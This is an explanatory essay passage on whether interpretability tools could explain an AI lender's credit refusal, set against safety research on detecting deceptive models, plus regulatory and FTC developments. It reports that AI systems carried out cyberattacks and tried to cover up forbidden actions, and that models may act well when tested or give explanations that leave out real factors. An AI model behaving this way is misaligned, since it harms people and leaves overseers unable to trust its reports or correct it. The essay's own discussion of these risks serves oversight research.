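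Researchers have begun to put neurons to practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the task. Other tools, known as lenses, show which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a lens that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they presented the work as preliminary.

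### Whether these methods could explain one refusal

If Ruiz's lender used an open model, its engineers could look for neurons that fired when the model processed her missed payments. They could switch those neurons off and run the model again. If the model then approved her, they would have good evidence that the missed payments contributed to the refusal.

Doing this for every applicant would be hard. In the Goodfire experiment, the model kept 320 neurons active in each layer for each token. A 1,000-token file in a model with 40 such layers would involve 12.8 million neuron responses, which someone would have to reduce to two or three reasons. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 account of circuit tracing, estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. AI agents can now do some of this work, but the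 lender would need a process reliable enough for thousands of letters.

Seeing inside the model also does not settle what should count as a principal reason. The engineers would face the same difficulty as a lender that changes one fact at a time. If either the missed payments or the move was enough on its own to refuse Ruiz, switching off the neurons for only one of them would not change the decision.

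If the lender used a closed model, it probably could not try any of this. Customers of models such as Claude normally send and receive text, without access to the neurons. Only the developer could carry out the analysis or give the lender the means to do so.

Asking the model about its own decision would not solve this either. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic researchers found in July 2026 that Claude can report on a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger share of its processing is automatic. If Ruiz's address affected the result only through the automatic processing, Claude might write a sincere-sounding explanation that left out the address.

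For most refusal letters, outside tests would serve the lender better, because it can change the facts about Ruiz without knowing anything about neurons.

Interpretability could be more useful to an auditor who suspects discrimination. Rerunning the model with a different address for Ruiz would not show whether it had used her address to infer her ethnicity. If neurons that represent ethnicity fired when the model processed the address, and switching them off changed the result, that would be strong evidence of discrimination.

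### Reasons for an applicant and evidence about a model's aims

Unlike Ruiz, AI safety researchers mostly want to know whether a model might deceive its users, seek power or evade control, including in situations nobody has tested.

| | A reason for Ruiz | Evidence about a model's aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Which facts about her led to the refusal? | How would the model behave if it had the chance to do serious harm? |
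| **Scope** | One decision that the lender has already made | Many situations, including ones that have not yet occurred |
| **Most practical test** | Change her data and rerun the model | Test its behaviour and inspect its internal activity |
| **Who has to understand the answer** | A layperson | Developers, specialist auditors and governments |
| **Cost of a wrong answer** | She cannot find or correct the error | The developer may release a dangerous model |

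A lender could give Ruiz an accurate reason for refusing her even if its model had a hidden tendency to sabotage other tasks. Researchers could also show that a model had no dangerous aims without learning why it had refused her.

Outside tests are more useful to lenders than to safety researchers. A lender knows which facts it wants to test and can change them one at a time. A researcher looking for deception may not know which situation would reveal it, and a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Amodei compared relying on a model's behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Safety researchers therefore have a much stronger reason to look inside the model.

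The two kinds of work do overlap. A tool that reliably detected reasoning missing from a model's written explanation could help safety researchers catch deception. It could also show a lender that its model had used Ruiz's neighbourhood when the stated reason was her missed payments. But lenders would then be benefiting from safety research, and the argument holds only if their demand advances that research.

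Pressure from lenders could even make models harder to trust. A lender wants a short, calm explanation that the applicant accepts and the regulator does not question. A developer might please lenders by training its model to write such explanations without checking them against the model's behaviour, but the explanations would then be worse evidence of what the model was doing.

### Other motives for the research

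Anthropic made interpretability central to the company when it was setting up its research programme in 2021, and describes the work on its website as "a foundation for AI safety". In a 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The company would very probably have pursued this research even without a rule requiring lenders to explain why they refuse credit.

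Interpretability work has become more urgent because Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain the causes to the public. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

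Lindsey also warned that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems.

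These motives combine safety, debugging and reputation. A developer whose model has attacked someone's computer needs to fix the fault and reassure its customers, whether or not any law requires an explanation. Selling interpretability to lenders is a weaker motive. Goodfire's website lists its product areas as language models and life sciences, which suggests even a company built around interpretability does not see lending as its main market.

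Still, if enough banks asked for a tested explanation tool, a developer might turn a laboratory method into a product sooner. That could benefit applicants, but it would probably teach researchers little about a model's aims.

Regulating frontier models directly would be more promising. In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early to make companies examine their models' internal workings, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He favoured requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability. In June 2026 he argued that the risks now justified binding rules modelled on those for aviation, with technical testing of frontier models. Under such a law, regulators could ask about dangerous behaviour directly, instead of relying on lenders to create demand for better explanations.

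### The FTC's inquiries into AI developers

The FTC has also begun to investigate frontier developers, but for reasons that have little to do with refusal letters. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer.

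Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and that people at other AI companies have received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The published accounts of these demands do not mention explaining decisions to the people they affect. The investigation could still encourage interpretability if the FTC pressed developers for better safeguards, since monitoring a model's internal activity is one possible safeguard. The FTC's interest in marketing could instead lead developers to promise less. If a developer promised banks an audit trail that its tools could not deliver, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive, and the easiest way for the developer to protect itself would be to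 stop making it.
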